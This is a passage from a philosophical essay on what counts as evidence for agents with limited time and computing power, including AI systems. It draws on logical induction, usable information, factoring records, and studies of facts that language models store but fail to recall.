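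Francesco Berto and Mark Jago have criticized the theory for not specifying which of these inferences an agent *should* make. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent that drew every conclusion within reach would fill its mind with trivialities, just as one that gathered every available piece of evidence would collect a lot of junk. This is a fair reply about belief, but an agent that has to act needs more guidance. The choice it faces provides some, because the inferences that matter are those that could change which act has the greatest expected value.

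### Short proofs that are hard to find

The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty because it leaves out the search for the right steps. Anyone who has the two large prime factors of a number can prove that they are its factors with a single multiplication. A count of steps would therefore class the factors of the number on the safe as easy to obtain. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) make the same criticism of an earlier logic that counted steps. They point out that the agent gains the knowledge in n steps only if it happens to choose the right line of reasoning.

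Their alternative borrows from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed for a task grows with the size of the input. A task counts as feasible if the time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They propose two tests for a formal theory of knowledge. Let A be a statement in the theory that attributes knowledge of F to the agent, and let |A| be its length.

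*Weak test: there is a fixed polynomial P such that whenever A is valid, F has a proof no longer than P(|A|).*

*Strong test: a single algorithm constructs a proof of F from any such A in polynomial time.*

The tests depend on A because statements differ in how much help they contain. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem gave nobody a proof of it, but the long formal expression that a computer produced as a proof of the Four Colour Theorem contains enough for another program to rebuild and check the proof.

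Artemov and Kuznets show that standard logics of knowledge fail the weak test unless NP = co-NP and the strong test unless P = NP. Most complexity theorists think both equalities are false. In both chess and tic-tac-toe, the rules determine how at least one player can avoid losing, so these logics treat the two games alike. But an ordinary adult can work out such a strategy only for tic-tac-toe.

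The tests are for formal theories, but something like the strong test also seems right for evidence. The factors of a large number have a short proof, so a standard modelled on the weak test would still require the system at the safe to enter them. A standard modelled on the strong test would not require this, because the system has no method that would find the factors in time.

What an agent can find also depends on the task. A computer that could never produce the factors of a 600-digit number can recognize them at once if someone suggests them. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo's theory of fragmented information suits such cases because it represents an agent's information as a table of what the agent can use for each task. Whether the agent has the factors then depends on the task. McCain's moderate view similarly lets a memory be evidence on one question but not another. The evidence-relative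 ought depends on the table entry for the choice the agent faces. Opening the safe requires finding the factors, so being able to recognize them doesn't help.

### Probabilities for unproved claims

An agent that runs out of time still needs probabilities for the claims it hasn't settled. Most people would put the probability that a given remote digit of π is a 7 at about 10 percent. The standard probability axioms allow only 0 or 1, since arithmetic settles the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) offers a theory that allows values in between.

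Their theory, logical induction, treats an agent's credences as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of ten cents corresponds to a credence of 0.1. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved claims, and the agent sets new prices. Traders, which are programs with rules for buying and selling, respond to the prices. The agent has to meet one condition:

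*Logical induction criterion: no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, where exploiting it means that the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.*

Suppose a quick program generates theorems whose proofs are extremely long. If the theorems' prices stayed well below a dollar, a trader could buy every one and collect when the proofs arrived. Under the criterion, the prices of later theorems must therefore approach a dollar long before anyone has proved them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. If no quick method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to ten cents as n grows.

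Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet the criterion. The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows how to find, for any given trader, prices at which that trader makes no trades, and how to combine more and more traders each day into a single "supertrader" whose trades determine the prices. The price of every claim converges, and the limiting prices together obey the axioms of probability. The agent also learns not to expect its later prices to differ from its present ones in any particular direction, just as a sensible person doesn't expect further thought on a hard question to shift their opinion in a particular direction.

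Logical induction doesn't guarantee good prices by a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon the prices become good. A trader can gain only a limited amount in a limited number of days, so the market would still meet the criterion if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense. The researchers also say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select what to reason about. Logical induction shows that an agent can have reasonable probabilities for claims it hasn't proved, but it doesn't determine what those probabilities should be at noon today, when a patient needs treatment. It also doesn't answer Savage's question about how to account for the effort of thinking.

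### How much information a limited reader can use

Another approach measures how much a body of data helps a reader with limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method f looks at the data x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to every possible answer y. A method pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so certainty about the truth costs nothing and a probability of ½ costs one bit. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can approach:

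H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Predictive V-information is the amount by which the data reduce it, where ∅ stands for having no data:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible method, this is Claude Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it is infeasible without the private key, even though the public key determines the private key.

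Suppose the message Y is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender generates a new key pair, mixes random padding into the message and encrypts the result. The data X are the public key and the encrypted text.

| Reader | Data | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Information about the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Public key and encrypted text | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
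| Feasible | Public key and encrypted text | 1 bit | Almost 1 bit | Almost 0 |
| Feasible | Decrypted text | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The padding is needed because a reader could otherwise encrypt 0 and 1 with the public key and see which result matched. The key pair must also be new. If everyone always used the same one, V would contain a fast method with the private key built in, and under the formula, every reader would count as having that method, even those who couldn't identify it.

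In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information they carry about something else. Processing can increase V-information, as decrypting the message does, and Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can "create usable information". As a measure of evidence, V-information is limited both by its reliance on the best method in V and because it is an average over many messages or patients, whereas an agent has to choose a treatment for one patient.

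V-information also requires someone to choose the question Y in advance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead consider everything that an observer could learn from some data within a time limit T. They look for the program P\* that runs within the limit and minimizes the sum of its own length and the surprise that remains when it predicts the data:

P\* = argmin_P { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

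The length of this program, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data and measures the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining surprise, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], measures what still looks random to the observer.

A good pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows why it is useful to separate randomness from learnable structure. For an unlimited observer, the string contains no more randomness than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time observer, it looks almost completely random and has hardly any structure to learn. They also trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that repeatedly update by a simple rule. The models soon learned all there was to learn under one rule and made no progress under another. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing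 power, and the measured epiplexity, or learnable structure, was high.

Epiplexity thus adds a distinction between data that a limited observer can't predict at all and data from which it can learn more with further work. This would help an agent decide whether to keep studying some records. But as Finzi and colleagues emphasize, epiplexity doesn't measure what the structure is useful for. A system could extract a great deal of structure from a hospital's files without learning anything about which drug will cure the patient.

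### Two answers hidden in public numbers

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record for factoring an RSA challenge number rose from 829 bits to 896 in September 2026. These numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how hard they are to factor. Eric Lu reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September with help from Claude, the company's AI system. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

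The 896-bit number had been public for more than twenty years, and its factors follow mathematically from the number itself. Whether they were available depends on the agent and the deadline. An organization with a large enough cluster might have found them earlier, while someone with one GPU of the same kind would have needed about thirty years even with the new software. Weis (2026) published the factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can now check them instantly. Larger numbers remain out of reach. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor, which would take roughly a trillion GPU-years.

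Computing power was not the obstacle in the other case. A US cryptographic standard adopted in 2000 uses elliptic curves whose parameters come from "seeds", long numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which is that agency employee Jerry Solinas made the seeds by scrambling joke sentences along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for recovering the original sentences, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

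In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to a research version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator, initialized from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reimplemented the procedure and confirmed the result, which dates the seeds to 1997–98. The seeds don't entail this origin, but each is 160 bits long, so a chance match is too unlikely to matter.

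Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even a search that tried a thousand candidate seeds for each second would make only 63 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in hours. Evidence does not seem to include whatever a feasible program could extract from the data, because then everyone with a computer and a copy of the standard would have had the answer since 2000. The human searchers had heard things that pointed towards a sentence, and one who bet a fortune on the clock in 2023 would have been guessing. Trying the clock would still have been a sensible experiment, so they were in a position to *come to know* the answer.

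A time limit on evidence should therefore include the time it takes to think of a method as well as the time to run it. Many people knew how to factor the 896-bit number, but its factors weren't part of their evidence in the sense that matters for action, because they lacked the hardware. The same is true of the origin of the seeds, because the people looking for it hadn't thought of the method, even though they had the hardware to run it.

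### Deadlines, hardware and untested methods

Polynomial time doesn't work as a limit for a single decision. For any particular number, there is a short program that just prints its factors, so factoring is hard only because of how the running time grows as the numbers get larger. The limit has to be in seconds, and the natural choice is the time left before the agent must act.

If a system has an hour but acts in the first minute, a calculation that takes half an hour can't guide what it does. The same argument applies to facts that an agent needs five minutes to remember. It seems best to treat a long calculation in the same way, as an act to perform first. The system's evidence then includes what it has already worked out and what it would see as soon as it considered the question. Under Kiesewetter's general constraint, if the system has decisive reason to calculate before a later choice,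 what it would learn can already bear on that choice.

This leaves "as soon as" vague and can lead to a regress. Deciding whether a calculation is worthwhile takes some thought, and so does deciding whether to give *that* any thought. At some point the agent has to follow a rule of thumb, such as a fixed limit on thinking for routine cases. We can judge the rule by how well it works over many cases, although in a particular case it may stop the agent just before it reaches a decisive result.

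On any version of the view, faster hardware gives an agent more duties. If two systems have the same family's test results, only a system fast enough to finish the calculation before choosing a drug can have a duty to do so. This looks strange if we say the systems have different evidence about the patient. It looks less strange if we say they have the same data but differ in what they can do with it, just as a strong swimmer ought to attempt a rescue that a weak swimmer should not.

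Having a method that works does not always make its answer available as evidence. Suppose a system has a thousand programs for inheritance calculations, one of which is correct, and it can't tell which. V-information would be calculated as if the system used the correct one. But if the system picked a program at random and acted on its output, it would be gambling. If the programs were for factoring instead, the system could run all thousand and multiply each pair of results to see which program had worked. So an untested method is good enough when the agent can quickly check its answers, but otherwise the agent needs some evidence that the method is reliable.

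The calculation arguably both revealed evidence and created it. The family's tests favoured A before the calculation, and nothing about the patient changed during it, so in that sense it revealed what the data already supported. But it also gave the system a new fact, that a calculation of known reliability came out at 0.99. The system can use this fact much as a doctor uses the reading on an instrument.

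On this account, an agent that changes its mind after further reflection can consistently hold that its data favoured A all along and that B was the right choice when it had no time to analyse them. This also eases the problem, raised in the review of Zimmerman's 2014 book, about an agent who finds an extra moment to reflect. The comparison with instruments has a limit, however, because an agent that treated every inference as an instrument reading would need a further inference to interpret each one and would never reach a conclusion. An agent has to make some simple inferences directly, such as the one from "POISONOUS TO INFANTS" to the danger to this infant.

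### The long calculation in the drug example

In the AI drug case, suppose one run of the inheritance calculation takes ten minutes. If the patient needs a drug within one minute, the system ought to give B, whose value is 80, even though a full analysis of the family's tests would show that A is 99 percent likely to be the cure.

With an hour to spare, the system should consider how reliable its calculations are. Suppose that before it starts, a correct calculation is equally likely to favour A or C, in either case at 0.99. As before, one run in ten goes wrong, and a faulty run is equally likely to favour either drug. Each run then favours the right drug, meaning the one that a correct calculation would favour, 95 percent of the time. If two runs are independent and both favour A, the probability that a correct calculation would favour A is

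0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.997

The probability that A is the cure is then about 0.997 × 0.99 + 0.003 × 0.01, or 0.987, which is above the threshold of 0.982.

| Thinking done so far | Probability that A is the cure | Expected value of A | Drug the system ought to give if it must act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −450 | B |
| One run, favouring A | 0.941 | 35 | B |
| Two independent runs, both favouring A | 0.987 | 86 | A |
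| A calculation known to be correct, favouring A | 0.99 | 89 | A |

Planning a single run would be a waste of time, because the system would give B whatever the result. Planning two is worthwhile. They agree about 90 percent of the time, and the system can then give the drug they indicate, which has an expected value of 86. If they disagree, it can still give B. The plan's expected value is about 85.4, which is 5.4 points more than giving B immediately, minus any loss from the delay. The gain is smaller, and perhaps zero, if the two runs tend to make the same mistakes.

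On the time-limited view, a system that has an hour and no pressing reason to hurry ought to do both runs. If it wastes the hour, it has done something wrong, but it still ought to give B when the patient can wait no longer.

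## Whether knowledge stored in a model's weights is the model's evidence

Thinking lets a model deduce what its data imply, but it can also help the model recall facts that are encoded in its weights and that it would not otherwise produce. One version of the AI drug case depends on such a fact. A paper in the training text reports that 99 in 100 people with the patient's rare condition have the form of the enzyme for which drug A is the cure. Whether this figure is part of the system's evidence depends largely on when and how the system would recall it. Two studies measure how often language models encode facts that they fail to produce.

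### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so a single answer is a poor test of what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look instead at how well a method of scoring answers separates right ones from wrong ones:

*Knowledge as ranking: a model's knowledge of the answer to a question, relative to a scoring method, is the share of pairs of one right and one plausible wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.*

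A share of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would generate the answer, or that it would label the answer correct if asked to judge it. Another method uses a classifier, a simple statistical program that learns from examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its input is the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes between taking in text and producing more. If the classifier ranks answers better than every output-based method, Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

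The researchers tested three open models of modest size, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, whose answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model marked them. The researchers added the true answer if it was missing.

The classifier did better than the best output-based method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked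 three pairs correctly, its own judgments of the answers ranked five correctly, and the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers the model generated were wrong. Yet in 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer first even though the model had never generated it. In 7.2 percent of the questions, this happened and the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1 percent.

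### Encoding without recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use only what models write, so their method also works for commercial models whose internal states are secret. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran 13 models on it, with eight responses to each task, and applied two tests:

*Encoding: a model encodes a fact if, without thinking, it usually reproduces the fact after reading the passage that leads up to it in the source.*

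*Knowledge: a model knows a fact if it usually gives the right answer to each of four questions about it, two in each direction.*

Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which band first played at the Boardwalk. The researchers ran the second test with and without letting the model think before answering. If a fact passes the first test but not the second, the model has stored it but can't reliably recall it.

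The strongest models in the study, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with it. Thinking allowed models designed for it to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly.

The passages, typically about 100 words long, may contain clues that let a capable model guess the answer. The smallest model encoded at most 15 percent of the facts from the same passages, so the clues don't give the answer away to every model, but a larger model could be better at using them. The test of knowledge, however, is strict, because a model must recall the fact in both directions. A model fails if it can recall where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. For a particular decision, an agent usually needs the fact in only one direction.

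The direction of a question matters because a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had documented this failure, called the reversal curse. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded when asked direct questions and 74 percent when asked reverse ones. But reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the curse is a failure of recall, since the models can recognize an association that they fail to produce. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

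Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of those from the most visited pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. A medical system might therefore store a statistic about a rare inherited condition but fail to recall it.

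### How thinking helps a model remember

Calderon and colleagues consider recall a simpler explanation for why thinking helps than inference from other facts, because questions like the one about Oasis need no chain of deductions. If inference were the main reason, thinking should also help with facts that the model does not encode, but it recovered only 5 to 20 percent of those. They acknowledge that a model may also lack the premises for inferring such facts.

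In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking at all, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation made a difference. Beyond a certain length, more filler stopped helping and could lower accuracy.

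Filler never helped as much as real thinking, in which the model often writes down related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. This short list restored most of the benefit of thinking. But the model sometimes invented related facts, and its final answer was more likely to be wrong when it did.

An answer that a model reaches by thinking may rest on false intermediate steps. Williamson's E=K limits an agent's evidence to what it knows, so even a true answer reached this way could fail to count as the model's evidence. A model's recall also depends on more than the facts it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not, by default, think as well as they could about recall questions, and that training could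 improve their thinking. Such training can make a stored fact easier to use without adding any new fact.

### Later studies of hidden knowledge

Giving a model the start of an answer can also help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token (a word or part of one) of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

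The cue gives away part of the answer, since someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris. To control for this, the researchers tested four of the models on questions for which the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. They compared the correct start with a wrong one that suited the same type of question and had about the same probability under the model. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. This supports the idea that models recognize some answers they can't produce, but the recognition is weak. When one model searched through 36 possible first characters without help, it gained little, because it usually ranked its own wrong start higher.

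Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, are more sceptical about hidden knowledge. They asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered yes every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a classifier reading the model's internal states would pick the valid one about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for the model's own output probabilities. Those probabilities always favoured yes, but usually more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Correcting this bias with a single number raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a larger model, the classifier's advantage over the output probabilities almost disappeared.

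This result doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their classifier with output probabilities, and they ranked answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the ranking. The result also comes from logic problems, which test something other than memory. Another result of Villuri and colleagues is a stronger objection. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the internal states did, and sometimes better, so a classifier can succeed without finding information that isn't visible in the text.

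Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for information found only in a model's own internal states. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that read a different model's internal states generally did about as well as those that read the model's own, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. When one model was right and the other wrong, classifiers that read the model's own states had an advantage of roughly 5 percent on factual questions and none in mathematics. This is what one would expect if each model has its own memory for facts, but it is only indirect support for hidden knowledge, since predicting that a model will be wrong doesn't require knowing the right answer.

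### What a classifier finds and what it supplies

The classifier in *Inside-Out* could hardly have supplied the facts itself. It learned from 2,000 other questions, and the researchers removed overlaps with the test questions, so it could not have learned who makes the Volvo B58. It may have learned what right answers tend to look like, but this is less likely to explain the result because the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, which were plausible too. A classifier that read another model's states would be a further check.

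The classifier supplies a way to use the information. How usable the information is depends largely on what is reading it, as with the encrypted message that Xu and colleagues discuss. A model's internal states may contain an answer that a classifier can extract but that the rest of the model's computation does not use.

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish carrying information from knowing. People can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. A classifier alone can't establish that a model differs from the snow in this respect.

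Choosing the generated answer that the classifier scored highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy reached 32 percent when the researchers added the true answer to the candidates in cases where the model never produced it, but an agent that lacks the answer can't do this for itself.

### Four ways of storing a fact

These experiments distinguish four cases that the phrase "stored in the weights" covers. On the narrow view, evidence is only what an agent currently has in mind, so in all four cases a fact isn't evidence until the model produces it. The wide view counts everything in memory as evidence, including the fact in all four cases. Intermediate accounts distinguish between the cases. The last column of the table assumes that the fact is the 99 in 100 figure and that evidence includes only what an agent would see as soon as it considered the question.

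| When the fact becomes usable | McCain's moderate view | E=K | Drug the system ought to give if it must act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls it at once when considering the choice | Evidence | Evidence, if the model knows it | A |
| The model recalls it only after thinking | Evidence, if reflecting on the choice includes that much thinking | Evidence, if the model already knew it | B |
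| The model recalls it only under a particular prompt | Not evidence unless considering the choice has the same effect | Unclear | B |
| Only an outside classifier can read it | Not evidence | Probably not evidence | B |

If the system has time to think and reason to expect that thinking will help, it ought to think before it gives any drug.

Prompts differ in how much information they supply. Asking how common the first form of the enzyme is among people with this condition only directs the system's attention, and the system could ask itself the same question. Quoting the opening of the original paper supplies more, and giving the first token of the answer supplies part of the answer. If the system needs one of these last two prompts to produce a fact, the fact is not available to it when it makes its choice, because it would first have to find the paper or the answer.

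In the drug case, the system would by stipulation produce the figure if asked directly. A competent medical system that sees a rare condition in a patient's notes should ask itself what is known about that condition. If the system routinely does this when choosing a drug, the figure is part of its evidence even on the moderate view.

A fact that only a classifier can read is even less available than the deeply buried childhood memory that counted against the wide view, because the model may never retrieve it even with more effort. If someone connected the classifier to the system and put its scores in the context, the scores would be evidence, but in the way that an instrument's readings are.

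Recognition complicates this picture because many decisions come with a list of options, and models can recognize more than they can produce. Here the system only has to judge which of two enzyme forms is more likely, rather than name the form unaided. But recognition would have to be very reliable to matter. If the system picked the right form 65 percent of the time, and that form matched the right drug 99 percent of the time, the probability that A is the cure would be 0.65 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.01, or about 0.65, far below the threshold of 0.982.

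### Tacit knowledge, belief and credence

On E=K, a stored fact is evidence only if the model knows it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. This is more than behaving as if one followed a rule but less than having the rule written down somewhere inside. Davies set three conditions:

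1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. Inputs that concern the same fact lead to their outputs through a common internal cause.
3. Those inputs share a property that engages this cause.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical feature. Budding replies that modern language models represent similar inputs in similar ways, and that this similarity is enough to engage the same mechanism. For the second condition, Budding relies on an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights. After such an edit, a model that had placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris places it in Rome, usually even when the prompt is reworded, and most unrelated answers stay the same.

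Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or changed unrelated answers, and later work found that edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as often, so the method may not locate the real cause. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only facts that help produce the model's outputs. A classifier may detect a fact that has no such effect, and Davies's account gives no reason to count that fact as knowledge. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense, as E=K requires.

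Ordinary knowledge is usually thought to require belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict badly. On this view, such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give it beliefs, because that training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth. This seems right, although human raters can reward only what looks true to them. The argument also gives the least support for counting stored facts as beliefs when they never affect an output, since rewards act on a model's internal states through its outputs.

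Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the usual ways of measuring credences. A model's reported confidence depends partly on chance, because software samples each token from the model's probabilities. Repeating the question many times helps, but the spread of answers depends on settings the user chooses. Output probabilities apply to tokens rather than to the claims that credences are about. Even internal states that correlate with the truth need not be beliefs, since a model's desires could in principle correlate with it too.

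These doubts are a bigger problem for the belief-relative ought than for the evidence-relative one, because the formula for expected value uses evidential probabilities, not credences. But if models have no beliefs, and knowledge requires belief, then on E=K a model has no evidence at all, not even a test result in its context. Applying the evidence-relative ought to models would then require replacing knowledge with something else, such as information that the model can reliably use when it acts. This would include facts that the model recalls at once and exclude those that only a classifier can read.

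### Training texts as forgotten evidence

Suppose the system does recall the figure of 99 in 100. The paper that reported the figure is not in the context, and the system may be unable to name the paper. This resembles Goldman's case of Ichabod, who has forgotten the evidence for a belief he still holds.

The training texts don't seem to be the model's present evidence. If an agent's evidence depends only on its current state, the texts don't count unless the weights preserve them. Weatherson argues that an agent can keep a fact about the past as evidence, but it doesn't follow that the agent keeps everything that once supported that fact. On E=K, the figure is evidence if the model knows it, but details of the paper that left no usable trace are not.

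It is also doubtful that the model ever had the texts as evidence. Ichabod presumably weighed his evidence before forming a belief, whereas in training a careful study and a popular mistake can both leave a trace in the weights. The model's memory may therefore be more like a habit picked up from many good and bad sources than like a conclusion whose grounds someone has forgotten.

What matters for the drug decision is how far the system can trust its memory. Suppose it doesn't count as knowing the figure but does know how often its recollections of this kind are right. Call that share *r*, and suppose that when a recollection is wrong, drugs A and C are equally likely to be the cure. The probability that A is the cure is then

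0.99r + 0.5(1 − r)

This exceeds the threshold of 54/55 only if *r* is above about 98.3 percent. A system whose memory is less reliable than that should look for the paper if it has time, even though it recalls what the paper reported.

### Findings that would move the dispute

*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of what models know rarely check what the models were trained on. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on texts that include some invented facts and one on texts that don't. If a classifier ranked the invented facts first only for the model trained on them, its ranking would reflect stored information and not just plausibility.

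That would still leave open whether the model can use the information. Researchers could test this by altering the internal signal that the classifier reads and checking whether the model's choices change. If the choices changed, the signal would be part of how the model decides, and there would be a case for counting at least some hidden facts as its evidence. If they didn't, the signal would be information that an observer can read but the model doesn't use.

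A simpler experiment would be the most useful one for the moderate view. Studies of recall use direct questions about a fact, but most decisions don't come with such a question. Researchers could give a model choices like the one between the drugs, where the best option depends on a fact that the model encodes but the context never mentions. If models regularly retrieved the fact and used it to choose, much of what they store would be evidence even on a fairly strict account. If they retrieved it only when asked, most of what they store would be more like the studies that Ray, the prejudiced scholar, remembers but hardly ever thinks of.

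## Whether information a search or tool call away is the agent's evidence

A language model may need to think for a long time to recall a fact that a search engine would return in a second. If the only difference is where the fact is stored, it seems arbitrary to count it as the model's evidence when it is in the weights but not when it is one query away. "The Extended Mind" gives the best-known argument against drawing such lines by location, using the example of a man who relies on a notebook as his memory.

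### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role in his life as the memory does in hers. They find it needlessly complicated to say that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, since the same extra step would appear in the explanation of nearly everything he does.

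Clark and Chalmers also argue that the obvious differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could lose her memory through surgery or drink. Otto retrieves information more slowly, but so does Inga's friend Lucy, who has a poor connection to her own memory, and Lucy still believes what she can easily retrieve. If she had to struggle to retrieve something, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help, they would hesitate to call it a belief. McCain made a similar distinction when he excluded Sara's deeply buried memory of rain.

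Gertler calls this claim about belief more contentious than the claim that a calculator can be part of someone's thinking. If the claim about belief is true, Otto may already know the address before he opens his notebook, and under Williamson's E=K the address would then already be part of his evidence. The strict accounts exclude a database record only if the database is outside the agent's mind.

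Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They doubt that a book consulted once would qualify, think the Internet would usually lack several of these features, and say that some cases in between may have no definite answer.

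In the AI drug case, a hospital database could have three of these features. The system might query it before every prescription, get a reply within about a second, and accept the reply. Only the past acceptance would be missing, because laboratory staff entered the test result and the system has never seen it. That feature seems more important for evidence than for belief. Otto's entry preserves something he once found out, whereas the system would be getting the test result for the first time.

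### Time, choice and trust

Suppose a taxi driver asks Otto which way to turn, and Otto has one second to answer while the notebook with the address is in his bag. The address can't guide his answer, whether or not he believes it. The same is true of Inga if she needs a minute to remember it. So the comparison between notebook and memory holds, and it supports a time limit on both. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that searching one's memory is much like searching one's surroundings. They suspect that this view would make the mind too small, but it looks right as an account of what an agent can act on.

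Counting a query's result as evidence in advance also removes the reason to make the query. If the test result were already part of the system's evidence, the probability that drug A is the cure would be 0.99 before the system looked, and A would have an expected value of 89. Looking would add nothing, so the system ought to give A immediately, even though the only thing that favours A is a result it hasn't read.

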